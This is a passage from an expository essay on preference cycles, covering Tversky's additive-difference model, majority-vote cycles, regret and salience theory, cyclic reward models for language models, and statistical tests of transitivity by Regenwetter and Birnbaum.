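φ₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + … + φₙ(sₙ(A) − sₙ(B)) > 0

Each φ is continuous, increases with the difference *d*, and satisfies φ(−*d*) = −φ(*d*), so a lead and an equal deficit get opposite values. If every φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum equals V(A) − V(B), and the rule is a weighted sum. Majority rule and the threshold rule are limiting cases in which each φ becomes a step function.

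Milder transformations can also produce cycles. Here are the flats again, with the differences left alone, replaced by their square roots, or squared (always keeping the original sign):

| Comparison | Space | Light | Quiet | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +12 | −20 | +10 | +2 | +2.2 | −156 |
| B minus C | +10 | +10 | −19 | +1 | +2.0 | −161 |
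| C minus A | −22 | +10 | +9 | −3 | +1.5 | −303 |

Because each option has a fixed total, the three plain sums add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Taking square roots shrinks large differences more than small ones. This makes all three sums positive, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Squaring exaggerates large differences and reverses the cycle, so the agent prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. The agent uses every criterion in both cases and doesn't change its mind about what matters. Tversky stressed that cycles can arise even when the chooser uses all the information.

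His theorem gives the exact conditions for transitivity, which depend on the number of criteria:

- With one criterion, choices are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive exactly when both criteria have the same transformation, apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more, they are transitive exactly when every transformation is a straight line, which makes the rule a weighted sum.

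An agent with two criteria can transform the differences in more ways without producing cycles, because when the criteria disagree it only has to compare one lead with one deficit. Taking the square root of both doesn't change which is larger. With three criteria, the agent may have to compare one lead with the sum of two deficits. Suppose A leads B by 9 on space and trails by 1 on light and 4 on quiet. Under square roots that is a tie, since 3 = 1 + 2. Suppose also that B leads C by 9 on space and trails by 4 on light and 1 on quiet, which is another tie. A then leads C by 18 on space and trails by 5 on both other criteria. The square root of 18 is about 4.24, while the square roots of the two deficits add up to about 4.47, so the agent prefers C to A. If small changes break the ties in favor of A over B and B over C, the preferences form a cycle. Only linear functions of the differences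 rule this out for every possible set of differences.

The theorem guarantees a cycle somewhere among all the options the model covers, but not necessarily among those an experimenter tests. Tversky thought the cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the transformations. Pirlot and Bouyssou later studied looser models, which replace addition and subtraction with more general operations and include many known rules as special cases.

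Tversky also extended the model to choice probabilities by letting the probability of choosing A over B rise with the sum. He showed that, with three or more criteria, weak stochastic transitivity then implies strong stochastic transitivity. The strong condition requires that if A is chosen over B and B over C at least half the time, A is chosen over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, rather than just at least half the time. A chooser who always satisfied the weak condition but sometimes violated the strong one would therefore not fit the extended model.

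### How often a vote produces a cycle

An agent that settles every choice by majority rule among its criteria may look transitive most of the time. Three options have six possible rankings, so three criteria can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Majority rule produces a cycle only if one criterion ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if all three rankings are reversed. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the criteria in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 percent. It rises to only about 8.8 percent with a very large number of criteria.

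By comparison, an agent that chose by coin toss would produce cycles on 25 percent of triples. An agent with a single ranking that answered wrongly on 6 percent of pairs would produce about as many cycles as the agent with three voting criteria. Repeating the questions would distinguish these last two agents, because the voting agent's cycles would recur on the same triples.

Adding options makes at least one cycle much more likely. Bouyssou and colleagues report that with 25 voters and 11 candidates, the chance that no candidate beats all the others is about even. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more random rankings, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. But the expected share of triples that are cyclic stays the same. With nine options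 and three random criteria, four or five of the 84 triples should be cyclic on average, compared with 21 if a coin toss decided each pairwise preference.

All these figures assume random rankings, which Bouyssou and colleagues call questionable even for elections. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any pattern of majorities, some set of voters produces it, so an experimenter can choose options that make cycles far more common. Cycles can also be rarer, or impossible, when the criteria have something in common.

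The economist Duncan Black found an important case of this. Suppose someone is setting a thermostat to cool, mild or warm, and judges the settings by comfort, cost and the health of the houseplants. The best setting may differ from one criterion to another, but on each criterion, settings get worse the further they are from the best one in either direction. Rankings like these are called single-peaked. They all fit the same order of the options, here from cool to warm.

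With single-peaked rankings, no criterion ranks mild last, so any criterion that ranks cool above mild must rank warm last. If a majority of criteria rank cool above mild, the same majority therefore ranks cool above warm, which rules out a cycle from cool to mild to warm and back to cool. The same argument starting from warm rules out the opposite cycle. This argument doesn't apply to the flats, because each of them comes last on one criterion.

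Such agreement is common even by chance. In 168 of the 216 combinations (78 percent), at least one option is never last, so the three rankings are single-peaked in some order. Of the remaining 48 combinations, 12 produce a cycle.

A stable cycle therefore rules out a fixed weighted sum, strict priority and every other rule that gives each option a single score. It doesn't show that the agent combines its criteria by vote, since thresholds, square roots or weights that depend on the pair could also produce a cycle. The absence of a cycle rules out much less. On any one triple, a vote among three random criteria produces a ranking 94.4 percent of the time and a weighted sum always does, so a transitive triple favours the weighted sum by a factor of only 1.06. Many transitive triples would be real evidence against a vote among random rankings, but not against a vote among criteria that share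 a left-to-right order, because such a vote never produces a cycle.

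## The case for one evaluator that compares options in pairs

An agent with a single aim can choose in cycles if the value it places on an option depends on the alternative, as it did for Bar-Hillel and Margalit's gambler. On this view, a cycle is evidence that the agent compares options instead of scoring them separately, whether it uses one criterion or many.

### Regret

Economists first worked out the idea for choices between bets. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982, and David Bell published a similar theory the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Regret theory assumes that when people choose between two bets, they anticipate the regret they would feel if the other bet would have paid more and the joy they would feel if it would have paid less.

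Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, set out the formulas. Each bet pays some amount in each possible state of the world, and state *s* has probability pₛ. Let M(x, y) be the value of receiving x when the other bet would have paid y. The net advantage of x over y is then

Ψ(x, y) = M(x, y) − M(y, x)

and the agent prefers bet X to bet Y if

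p₁Ψ(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙΨ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0

The generalized theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1987 compares two options with a skew-symmetric function Ψ, whose sign flips when the options are swapped. Ψ need not come from one score per option. In their original version, Ψ(x, y) = Q(c(x) − c(y)), where c(x) is the pleasure of simply being given x and Q turns a difference in pleasure into a strength of feeling. If Q is a straight line, the agent maximises the expected value of c and its choices never form a cycle. Loomes and Sugden instead assume what they call regret aversion, meaning that Q gets steeper as the difference grows, so one large regret outweighs two smaller ones that add up to the same difference.

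A bet involves regret only if the agent could have taken another bet, so regret can't rank or score the options by itself, as a criterion does. Although Bell's description of a person who gives up some money to avoid regret sounds like a trade-off between two criteria, it therefore isn't one.

### The reversed cycle

The scores of the three flats can also serve as the payoffs of three bets, with the columns as three equally likely states:

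| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 29 |

If c(x) = x and Q squares each difference but keeps its sign, the sums are the same as for the flats: −156 for A against B, −161 for B against C and −303 for C against A. Multiplying by the probability of one third doesn't change any of the signs. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, which is the majority cycle in reverse.

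The reversal follows from regret aversion. In state 1, an agent going round the majority cycle is ahead by 12 (A over B), ahead by 10 (B over C) and behind by 22 (C over A). Squaring each difference and keeping its sign gives 144 + 100 − 484 = −240. The same sum is −200 in state 2 and −180 in state 3, for a total of −620. The majority cycle would require all three comparisons to be positive, which is impossible because their sum is negative. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, prove that no regret-averse agent can have the majority cycle for any set of payoffs with these three orders. Such an agent may still have a ranking or the reversed cycle.

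Tversky's additive-difference model gives the same calculation for an agent with three criteria, with criteria in place of states and a φ for each criterion in place of pₛQ. An agent that squares its differences on space, light and quiet would make the same choices as the gambler, so the cycle could come from an agent with three criteria or one. The direction of the cycle can rule out either a majority vote or regret aversion. But it doesn't reveal the number of criteria, because a gambler whose Q takes square roots would have the same cycle as a majority vote.

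An experimenter can still learn something by changing the probabilities. If state 2 becomes twice as likely as each of the others, then under regret theory the term for state 2 must count exactly twice as much as each other term. Light, space and quiet have no probabilities, so no theory of criteria makes a corresponding prediction.

### Salience and separate draws

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a different psychology in 2012. In their salience theory, the agent feels no regret, but states in which the two payoffs differ sharply attract more of its attention. It prefers X to Y if the sum over all states of

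pₛ · f(σ(xₛ, yₛ)) · [v(xₛ) − v(yₛ)]

is positive. Here v is the value of a payoff, σ measures how much the pair of payoffs stands out, and f turns that into a weight. Lanzani (2019), in *Axiomatic Salience*, explains the idea with an extreme case in which the agent attends only to the state with the largest difference. Among the three bets, that agent would compare A and B in state 2, B and C in state 3, and C and A in state 1. It would choose B, C and A respectively, which is the reversed cycle again.

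Herweg and Müller show that salience theory is a special case of generalized regret theory. Swapping the two payoffs leaves σ unchanged but flips the sign of the difference in value, so the product of σ and that difference qualifies as a Ψ. If σ also grows as the payoffs move apart, this Ψ satisfies regret aversion. They also show that original regret theory is a special case of salience theory. The example suggests why, since squaring a difference of 20 is the same as giving it a weight of 20. When the agent compares A with B, state 2 gets 20/42 of the weight, or 48 percent, although its probability is a third. The agent would make the same choices whether it dreaded the regret or noticed that state more.

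Both theories compare payoffs that occur in the same state. Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, also from 1982, covers bets whose outcomes come from separate draws. The agent compares every payoff of X with every payoff of Y and prefers X if the sum over all these pairs of

pᵢ · qⱼ · φ(xᵢ, yⱼ)

is positive, where pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities of the two payoffs and φ is skew-symmetric. ("Bilinear" means that the formula is linear in the probabilities of each bet.) Herweg and Müller note that for independent bets, Loomes and Sugden had shown this to be a special case of their generalized theory.

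With separate draws and squared differences, the nine comparisons add up to +132 for A against B, +59 for B against C and +195 for A against C. The agent now ranks the bets A, B, C, although the payoffs, the odds and its way of comparing them are the same as before. So the reversed cycle came entirely from which payoffs fell in the same state. Other bets can produce cycles even with separate draws.

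Lanzani (2023) proves a general version of this connection in *Correlation Made Simple*. If an agent's choices between two bets depend on which of their payoffs occur together, then transitivity is the standard axiom of expected utility that must be given up. Bar-Hillel and Margalit's three gambles make this plausible. Each pays $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability, so an agent that ignored which payoffs occur together would have no reason to prefer one gamble to another.

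A regretful agent may also be harder to exploit than its cycles suggest. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend the theory to choices among more than two options. They show that an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences need not cycle forever, and that nobody can money-pump it into bankruptcy. The pump depends on a preference between two options still holding when a third is available, and under a theory based on comparison it need not hold.

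### Do people choose in the predicted cycles?

Loomes and colleagues started from a well-known puzzle called preference reversal. People often put a higher price on a long shot with a large prize than on a likelier win of a smaller prize, but choose the likelier win when they have to pick one. Regret theory can explain this as a cycle. Here is an example with invented payoffs that follow the pattern of their design:

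| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (long shot) | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B (likelier win) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C (sure amount) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the states are equally likely and the agent squares the differences between payoffs, it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Its choices involving C imply that it values A at more than 5 and B at less than 5, yet it chooses B over A.

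Earlier experiments could not establish that preferences were cyclic, because they combined choices with prices. People might use one mental process to set a price and another to choose. Experimenters also used procedures to make people state honest prices, and paid them for one randomly drawn task. Either practice might distort the answers of people whose preferences were transitive. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked people only to choose between two options at a time. They still found systematic violations of transitivity, in a pattern that matched the earlier reversals and fitted regret theory.

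The way the choices are displayed could also explain the cycle. People give more weight to an outcome when it appears in two columns than when it appears in one, which is called an event-splitting effect. Suppose that each choice in the example is shown with as few columns as possible. The choice between A and B needs three columns, and B's payoff of 8 fills two of them, which makes B look better. The choice between B and C needs only two, because states 1 and 2 have the same pair of payoffs, so B loses that advantage. The choice between A and C also needs only two, which hides that C pays more in two states. All three effects push the agent towards the cycle that regret theory predicts, even if the agent feels no regret.

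Humphrey reports that Starmer and Sugden raised event-splitting and the framing of the choices as alternative explanations, and re-ran the original tests with both in mind. The same problem arose in tests of salience theory. *Salience or event splitting*, a study of risk-taking, points out that several experiments supporting the theory changed the number of displayed states whenever they changed how the payoffs lined up. The paper adds that changing the display alone should make no difference under salience theory, so those experiments could not separate the theory from an effect of the layout.

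Even a cycle in the right direction doesn't prove that any single person has cyclic preferences. As with May's students, people who alternate between rankings can produce more cycles in one direction than in the other. *Risky decision making* (2016), which reports a later test of transitivity, describes the 1991 evidence for systematic intransitivity as not decisive.

A more demanding test would use bets tailored to each person. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, objected that earlier experimenters gave everyone the same bets, which might provoke cycles in only a few people. They describe someone with mild regret aversion (differences raised to the power 1.05) and slightly diminishing pleasure from money (amounts raised to the power 0.8). This person would choose in cycles if the payoffs rose in equal steps of pleasure, but not if they rose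 in equal steps of money.

They recruited 54 students in Rotterdam and measured those steps for each one. Each student first found the amount x₁ that made a one-third chance of x₁, with 11 otherwise, as good as a one-third chance of the starting amount x₀, with 16 otherwise. Repeating the question from x₁ gave x₂, and so on up to x₅. Each step made up for the same drop from 16 to 11, so under regret theory all five steps were equally large for that student. They used further questions to measure how steeply Ψ rose with the difference.

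The students then chose among 14 sets of three bets built from their own amounts. One set, with three equally likely states, looked like this in steps above x₀:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each bet totals 10 steps, so someone who maximises expected pleasure would find all three equally good. A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in the other two. The same is true of B against C and of C against A. Even slight regret aversion should tip each choice towards the bet with the two-step lead, producing a cycle. Majority rule across the states would produce the reverse cycle.

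Baillon and colleagues found only a few cycles, which is a serious problem for regret theory because they had designed the bets so that almost any amount of regret aversion would produce cycles. The result is also surprising under expected utility, since students who found the bets equally good and guessed would have chosen in cycles a quarter of the time. The students were probably choosing on some other basis. Prospect theory, in which a payoff's weight depends on its rank within its own bet, predicted the choices better, and it is transitive.

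The test covered regret theory, Fishburn's utility, the additive-difference model and a related model in which people compare probabilities as well as payoffs. It did not cover rules that look at one attribute at a time and may stop early, such as Tversky's threshold rule. Baillon and colleagues leave open whether comparisons between bets play some part, but they found no conclusive reason to give up transitivity.

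*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which subjects' choices, taken together, did depend on how the payoffs lined up, but in the opposite direction from what regret and salience theory predict. A minority of the subjects produced this pattern. If these people give a large difference less weight than the combined weight of the smaller differences that make it up, any cycles among the three bets would run in the same direction as a majority vote's. An observer might then mistake a single evaluator for several voting criteria.

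### Cycles from a single biological aim

The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its fitness if the options on offer carry information about the future. An option's worth can then depend on its rival even if feelings and attention play no part.

Suppose a bird feeds at one of three sites, and the sites with more food are more dangerous. Its chance of surviving the day is 99 percent at A, 98 percent at B and 97 percent at C. In mild weather it survives the night wherever it has eaten, so it should choose A over B and B over C. But suppose A and C are available together only before a frost, when the bird has a 50 percent chance of surviving the night after feeding at A and a 70 percent chance after feeding at C. Its chance of surviving both the day and the night is then about 50 percent at A and 68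 percent at C, so it should choose C over A. Each choice gives the bird the best chance of being alive in the morning, and together the three choices form a cycle.

A single calculation gives all three choices, because food and safety each matter only through their effect on survival. The bird may still look as if it treats them as two criteria and gives food more weight when it sees A beside C. If an experimenter offered the bird A and C in a warm laboratory, it might still choose as if a frost were coming.

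"A before a frost" is arguably a different option from A in mild weather, but anyone allowed to redescribe options this way can explain away any cycle. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence that the pair predicts a frost. An experimenter could raise birds where the two sites appear together in all weathers and see whether the cycle disappears.

Preference cycles can also occur in a much simpler animal, a millimetre-long worm. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a combination of odour doses at which worms choosing between pairs preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters ruled out a Condorcet paradox, in which pooling the choices of worms with different rankings would produce the cycle. They traced the behaviour to unequal effects of the odours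 on one another within single sensory neurons. On this account, the worm's senses already distort the comparison, so no vote among criteria is needed to explain the cycle. The experimenters had to search for the right doses, however, so the result does not show how common such cycles are.

### Comparators that learn

Engineers have built evaluators of this kind to train language models. They usually begin with a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to predict which of two responses they would prefer. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response one number. The probability that people prefer A to B depends on A's number minus B's, so the model can't represent a cycle.

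*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces an alternative called the General Preference Model. It gives each response a list of coordinates, in pairs, and compares two responses by a fixed skew-symmetric formula. For one pair of coordinates, a response at (v₁, v₂) gets the following score against one at (w₁, w₂):

v₂w₁ − v₁w₂

If both points lie on a circle of radius 1, this is the sine of the angle between them. A response therefore beats every response that lies less than half a turn behind it. If C is at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each winner scores 0.87, which the model converts into a choice probability of about 70 percent.

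With more coordinates, the model adds the scores from several circles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that *k* circles are enough to reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores among *k* responses, however many cycles it contains. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula back to the skew-symmetric bilinear utility and explains that the model learns how much weight to give each circle for each prompt.

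Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in this design. People may prefer one excellent response to three others that form a cycle. A single circle can't represent this, because the three responses are spread around it and no point has all of them within half a turn behind it. More circles help, but for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score *r* to the comparison:

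score of A against B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The three bets show how such a division works. A's average result against all three bets, counting 0 against itself, is (−156 + 0 + 303)/3 = 49. The averages for B and C are about −1.7 and −47.3, so the ranking is A, B, C. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the pairwise results leaves a cycle in the reverse direction, with a strength of about 207 at every step. The regretful gambler's choices thus contain an ordinary ranking, obscured by the cycle.

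Huang and colleagues report that their model beat both earlier models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with a gain of 1.23 percent on Google's small Gemma-2B-it. It did particularly well on questions where several answers are equally good. These results show that the model is useful, but they are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because a model can handle ties better without finding cycles.

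The score *r* is a criterion because it ranks the responses by itself, but the extra coordinates are not. They give positions on a circle, which has no best or worst point. Sorting the responses by their first coordinate does produce a ranking, but that ranking depends on the direction of the axes, which is as arbitrary as the direction at the top of a map. Turning the whole circle by 50 degrees changes the ranking without changing a single comparison.

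An observer who sees only the choices can still always describe them as the result of either a vote or a single comparator. By McGarvey's theorem, some set of rankings would produce the same majorities, and the circles can copy the results of any vote. Training data for reward models often combine many people's judgements, so a single comparator may even have learned its cycle from majority votes among annotators who each ranked the options consistently.

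## The case for noise and shifting rankings

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that alone can produce cycles in their answers. Two explanations of this variation don't require cyclic preferences. The chooser may have one ranking and sometimes pick the wrong option, by misreading a number or pressing the wrong button. Or every choice may follow a ranking perfectly, but the ranking changes between trials, as it did for the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she had just taught. Although both can be called noise, they allow different patterns of choices, and only the first assumes a single ranking.

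### Bounds on the cycle sum

The cycle sum is P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A). If an agent's combined criteria produce this cycle and it makes no errors, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, so its cycle sum is 3.

If a chooser ranks A above B above C and errs independently on each pair less than half the time, they take A over B and B over C on most trials, but C over A on fewer than half. Any other ranking also contradicts at least one of these three choices, so a single ranking with independent errors never puts all three probabilities above one half. If the error rate is *e* on every pair, the three probabilities sum to (1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*) + *e* = 2 − *e*. The sum can be higher if the chooser finds A against C much harder than the other pairs, but it stays below 2.5, because two of the probabilities are at most 1 and the third is below one half.

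Such a chooser always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A over C) to be at least one half whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. The chooser satisfies it only if they err no more often on A against C than on either of the other pairs. This is likely when A and C are easy to tell apart, but less likely when comparing them means weighing a much bigger prize against much worse odds.

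Regenwetter and colleagues favour a mixture of rankings, in which each choice follows one ranking drawn from several. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. Each ranking agrees with one or two of the three choices in the cycle, because agreeing with all three would make it a cycle and agreeing with none would make it the reverse cycle. The cycle sum of any mixture therefore lies between 1 and 2.

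The three rankings in the running example reach the upper limit. If the chooser draws them equally often, each probability is 2/3, as with the adviser's meeting places, and the sum is 2.

This mixture violates weak stochastic transitivity. Changes in a chooser's ranking can produce such violations, although errors around one ranking cannot, so Tversky was only partly right that inconsistency alone could not explain them. A researcher who takes the more frequent answer to each question is in effect taking a majority vote among the rankings the chooser held at different times, and the results can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

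A chooser can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting any mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser, who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time. If he ranked A above B on 90 percent of days and B above C on 90 percent, both would hold on at least 80 percent of days. He would then rank A above C on at least 80 percent of days, but he picks A over C only 70 percent of the time. His cycle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. His choices would still fit a single ranking, with A first and C last, if he erred 10 percent of the time on each of the first two pairs and 30 percent of the time on the last.

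| Chooser | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(C over A) | Cycle sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Fits an error-free mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| One ranking, 20% errors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Three rankings in turn | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | No | Yes |
| One ranking, errors of 10%, 10% and 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | Yes | No |
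| Fixed cycle, 40% errors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Fixed cycle, 20% errors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | No | No |
| Fixed cycle, no errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No | No |

Neither condition implies the other, so *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tests the choices of language models against both.

Errors pull every probability towards one half and the cycle sum towards 1.5. A chooser with a fixed cycle who errs on more than a third of trials will therefore look like a mixture of rankings. A sum above 2.5 would rule out a mixture of rankings even with errors, as long as each error rate is below one half. Between 2 and 2.5, an observer has to estimate the errors before concluding anything.

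### Tversky's participants again

Tversky's test had rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of his eight participants. In 1985 the mathematical psychologists Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had compared his results with the wrong statistical distribution. The usual tables for his kind of test don't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities, because the best-fitting values often lie on the edge of what the hypothesis allows. With the right distribution, only one participant's violation was significant.

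Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found that in two decades Tversky's paper was cited more than 600 times and the correction fewer than 25 times. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and sided with Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the models compared in that analysis did not include a mixture of rankings.

The choice rates reported earlier are close to what a mixture allows. Tversky's predicted cycle ran through five gambles, from *a* to *e* and back. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the cycle's five preferences, so their probabilities in a mixture can add up to no more than 4. The observed rates add up to 4.10 for participant 1 and 4.25 for participants 3 and 6. All three totals are over the limit, but each rate is based on only twenty choices, so the totals have a standard error of nearly 0.2.

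Regenwetter and colleagues tested the limits on all the triples together. For up to five options, this is enough to decide whether some mixture of rankings fits. Six of the eight participants fell outside the limits, but only participant 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), and participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). This is weak evidence for cyclic preferences, especially since Tversky had picked these eight because they showed signs of them.

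It is not a strong case for a mixture either. To get close to a total of 4, participants 1, 3 and 6 would have to draw nearly all their rankings from the five that break the cycle only once. One of these is *c, d, e, a, b*. Someone with that ranking likes the $4.50 gamble best, yet prefers the $5.00 gamble to the $4.75 one, even though the $4.75 gamble is closer to their favourite in both prize and odds. If the participants had shifted only between wanting larger prizes and wanting better odds, we would expect single-peaked rankings, with each gamble less attractive the further it was from the current favourite. A mixture of single-peaked rankings would not have violated weak stochastic transitivity, by Black's argument about majorities. The mixture fits the numbers, but nobody has explained why the participants would have held such rankings.

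Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the answers of many people, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, and chance alone would produce about five significant results. In pooled data, however, a mixture of rankings may only mean that different people rank the options differently.

### A replication without screening

To get better data on individuals, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 University of Illinois students who were not selected for signs of intransitivity. The students chose between pairs of gambles from three sets of five. One set used Tversky's odds with prizes adjusted for inflation, and another had prizes and odds that gave every gamble an expected value of $8.80. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates for goods such as about 40 coffees or 15 sandwiches. Each student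 saw all ten pairs in each set twenty times, with other gambles in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real.

The 18 students and three sets gave 54 tests of the mixture, of which two were significant at the 5 percent level. That is slightly fewer than chance would produce, but both came from the same student, participant 16, and each had a p-value below 0.01. Two false alarms would be unlikely to fall on one person, so this student may have been a real exception.

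The test had reasonable power on average. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 sets of probabilities outside the mixture model's limits, the test rejected the model about 77 percent of the time. It would reject the model much less often for a chooser whose probabilities were only just outside those limits.

A person can also fit the mixture while choosing in a very disorderly way. Participant 13 fitted it perfectly on the gambles with equal expected values, yet chose in cycles on 49 of 200 triples when the researchers combined the answers round by round. Someone tossing a coin would average 50 and would also fit the mixture perfectly, because drawing one of the six rankings at random for every choice gives the same probabilities. Failing to reject transitivity therefore doesn't show that a student had preferences at all, though the researchers did include some choices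 with an obviously better gamble to discourage guessing.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, attribute the conflicting results in this literature to differences in how researchers model variation in choices. They ask how transitivity holds or fails, not only whether it holds. Their question matters here because a person can be transitive with one ranking or with ten.

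### Separating errors from true preferences

Someone who answers the same question differently the second time may have made a mistake or changed their mind. To distinguish the two, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used the true-and-error model in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. They asked many people each question twice and assumed that nobody's true preference changed in between, so any switch must be due to error.

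Suppose the error rate on a pair is *e*. A person switches by answering correctly once and wrongly once, in either order, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 32 percent of people switch, *e* is 20 percent. Let *p* be the share who truly prefer A. The share who choose A both times is

*p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²

because some of them prefer A and made no error, while the others prefer B and erred twice. If 34 percent choose A both times, *p* is one half. If only 4 percent do, *p* is zero, since errors alone would produce that many.

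With three pairs, there are eight possible true patterns, six rankings and two cycles, and the model estimates the share of people who have each. Asking about each pair twice helps distinguish true cycles from errors, because errors seldom produce the same cycle twice. If 20 percent of choices are errors, someone with the ranking A, B, C gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on 12.8 percent of passes. Someone who truly has that cycle gives it on 51.2 percent, four times as often. The chances of giving it on both passes are 1.6 and 26.2 percent, a ratio of sixteen to one.

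The model estimates errors from switches alone, without assuming that true preferences are transitive. This answers an objection to earlier error models. In 1993, Sopher and Gigliotti attributed apparent cycles to error by assuming transitivity and letting the error rates be as high as necessary, in some cases above 25 percent.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested Tversky's gambles on 417 students, and on another 327 with prizes a hundred times as large. They focused on choices among the two extreme gambles and the middle one, which each student made twice. In the first group, five students showed Tversky's predicted cycle both times, five showed the reverse cycle both times, and 220 ranked the gambles by probability of winning both times. In the second group, only one student repeated the predicted cycle and only one repeated the reverse. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5 percent of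 the first group and 1 percent of the second truly had cyclic preferences.

The simple model didn't fit perfectly. Students slightly favoured whichever gamble came second, and some made far more errors than others. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez used separate error rates for reliable and less reliable students in the first group, the model fit acceptably and the estimate fell to 3 percent.

These students saw the odds as numbers, while Tversky's participants had judged them from the black part of a disc. A second experiment with discs and no numbers produced slightly more cycles, but still few. Birnbaum later suggested that Tversky's cycles might have been real, caused by an illusion in which two nearly equal discs look the same. A person could then make cyclic choices while judging each gamble by an ordinary combination of prize and apparent odds.

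### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences, but thinks their method could not have found it reliably. His main objection is that they analysed how often people chose each option in a pair and ignored which answers occurred together. He imagines two choosers who each answer all three questions once in every one of 100 blocks of trials:

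| Pattern within a block | First chooser | Second chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| Cycle sum | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The first chooser is transitive in every block and the second in none, but their choice probabilities are almost identical. Both pass the mixture test. The second passes because its two cycles contribute 3 and 0 to the sum, and the average happens to fall below 2.

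Regenwetter and colleagues can rule out both choosers only by assuming that every answer is independent of the others. Under that assumption, choice probabilities of 2/3 would produce the first cycle in about 30 percent of blocks, whereas one chooser never produces it and the other produces it in 66 percent. The combination of answers within a block would then add no information beyond the choice probabilities.

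Independence also makes the analysis manageable. Five options and twenty repetitions of each pair allow 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, which *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* reduces to ten probabilities, one per pair, by treating the choices as independent. Researchers try to justify this assumption by putting unrelated choices between the relevant ones, so that people can't remember their earlier answers. Birnbaum replies that nobody knows how many unrelated choices are enough, and that researchers should test independence instead of assuming it.

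He first tested it on the 327 students. When they chose between the two extreme gambles, 72 chose the one with the larger prize the first time and 59 the second time. If their answers were independent, about 13 students would have chosen it both times, but 43 did. Independence failed badly on all ten pairs, while the true-and-error model fitted them all with the same number of parameters. This result is convincing about groups, but it doesn't show that one person's answers depend on each other, because students with different but stable preferences would produce it too.

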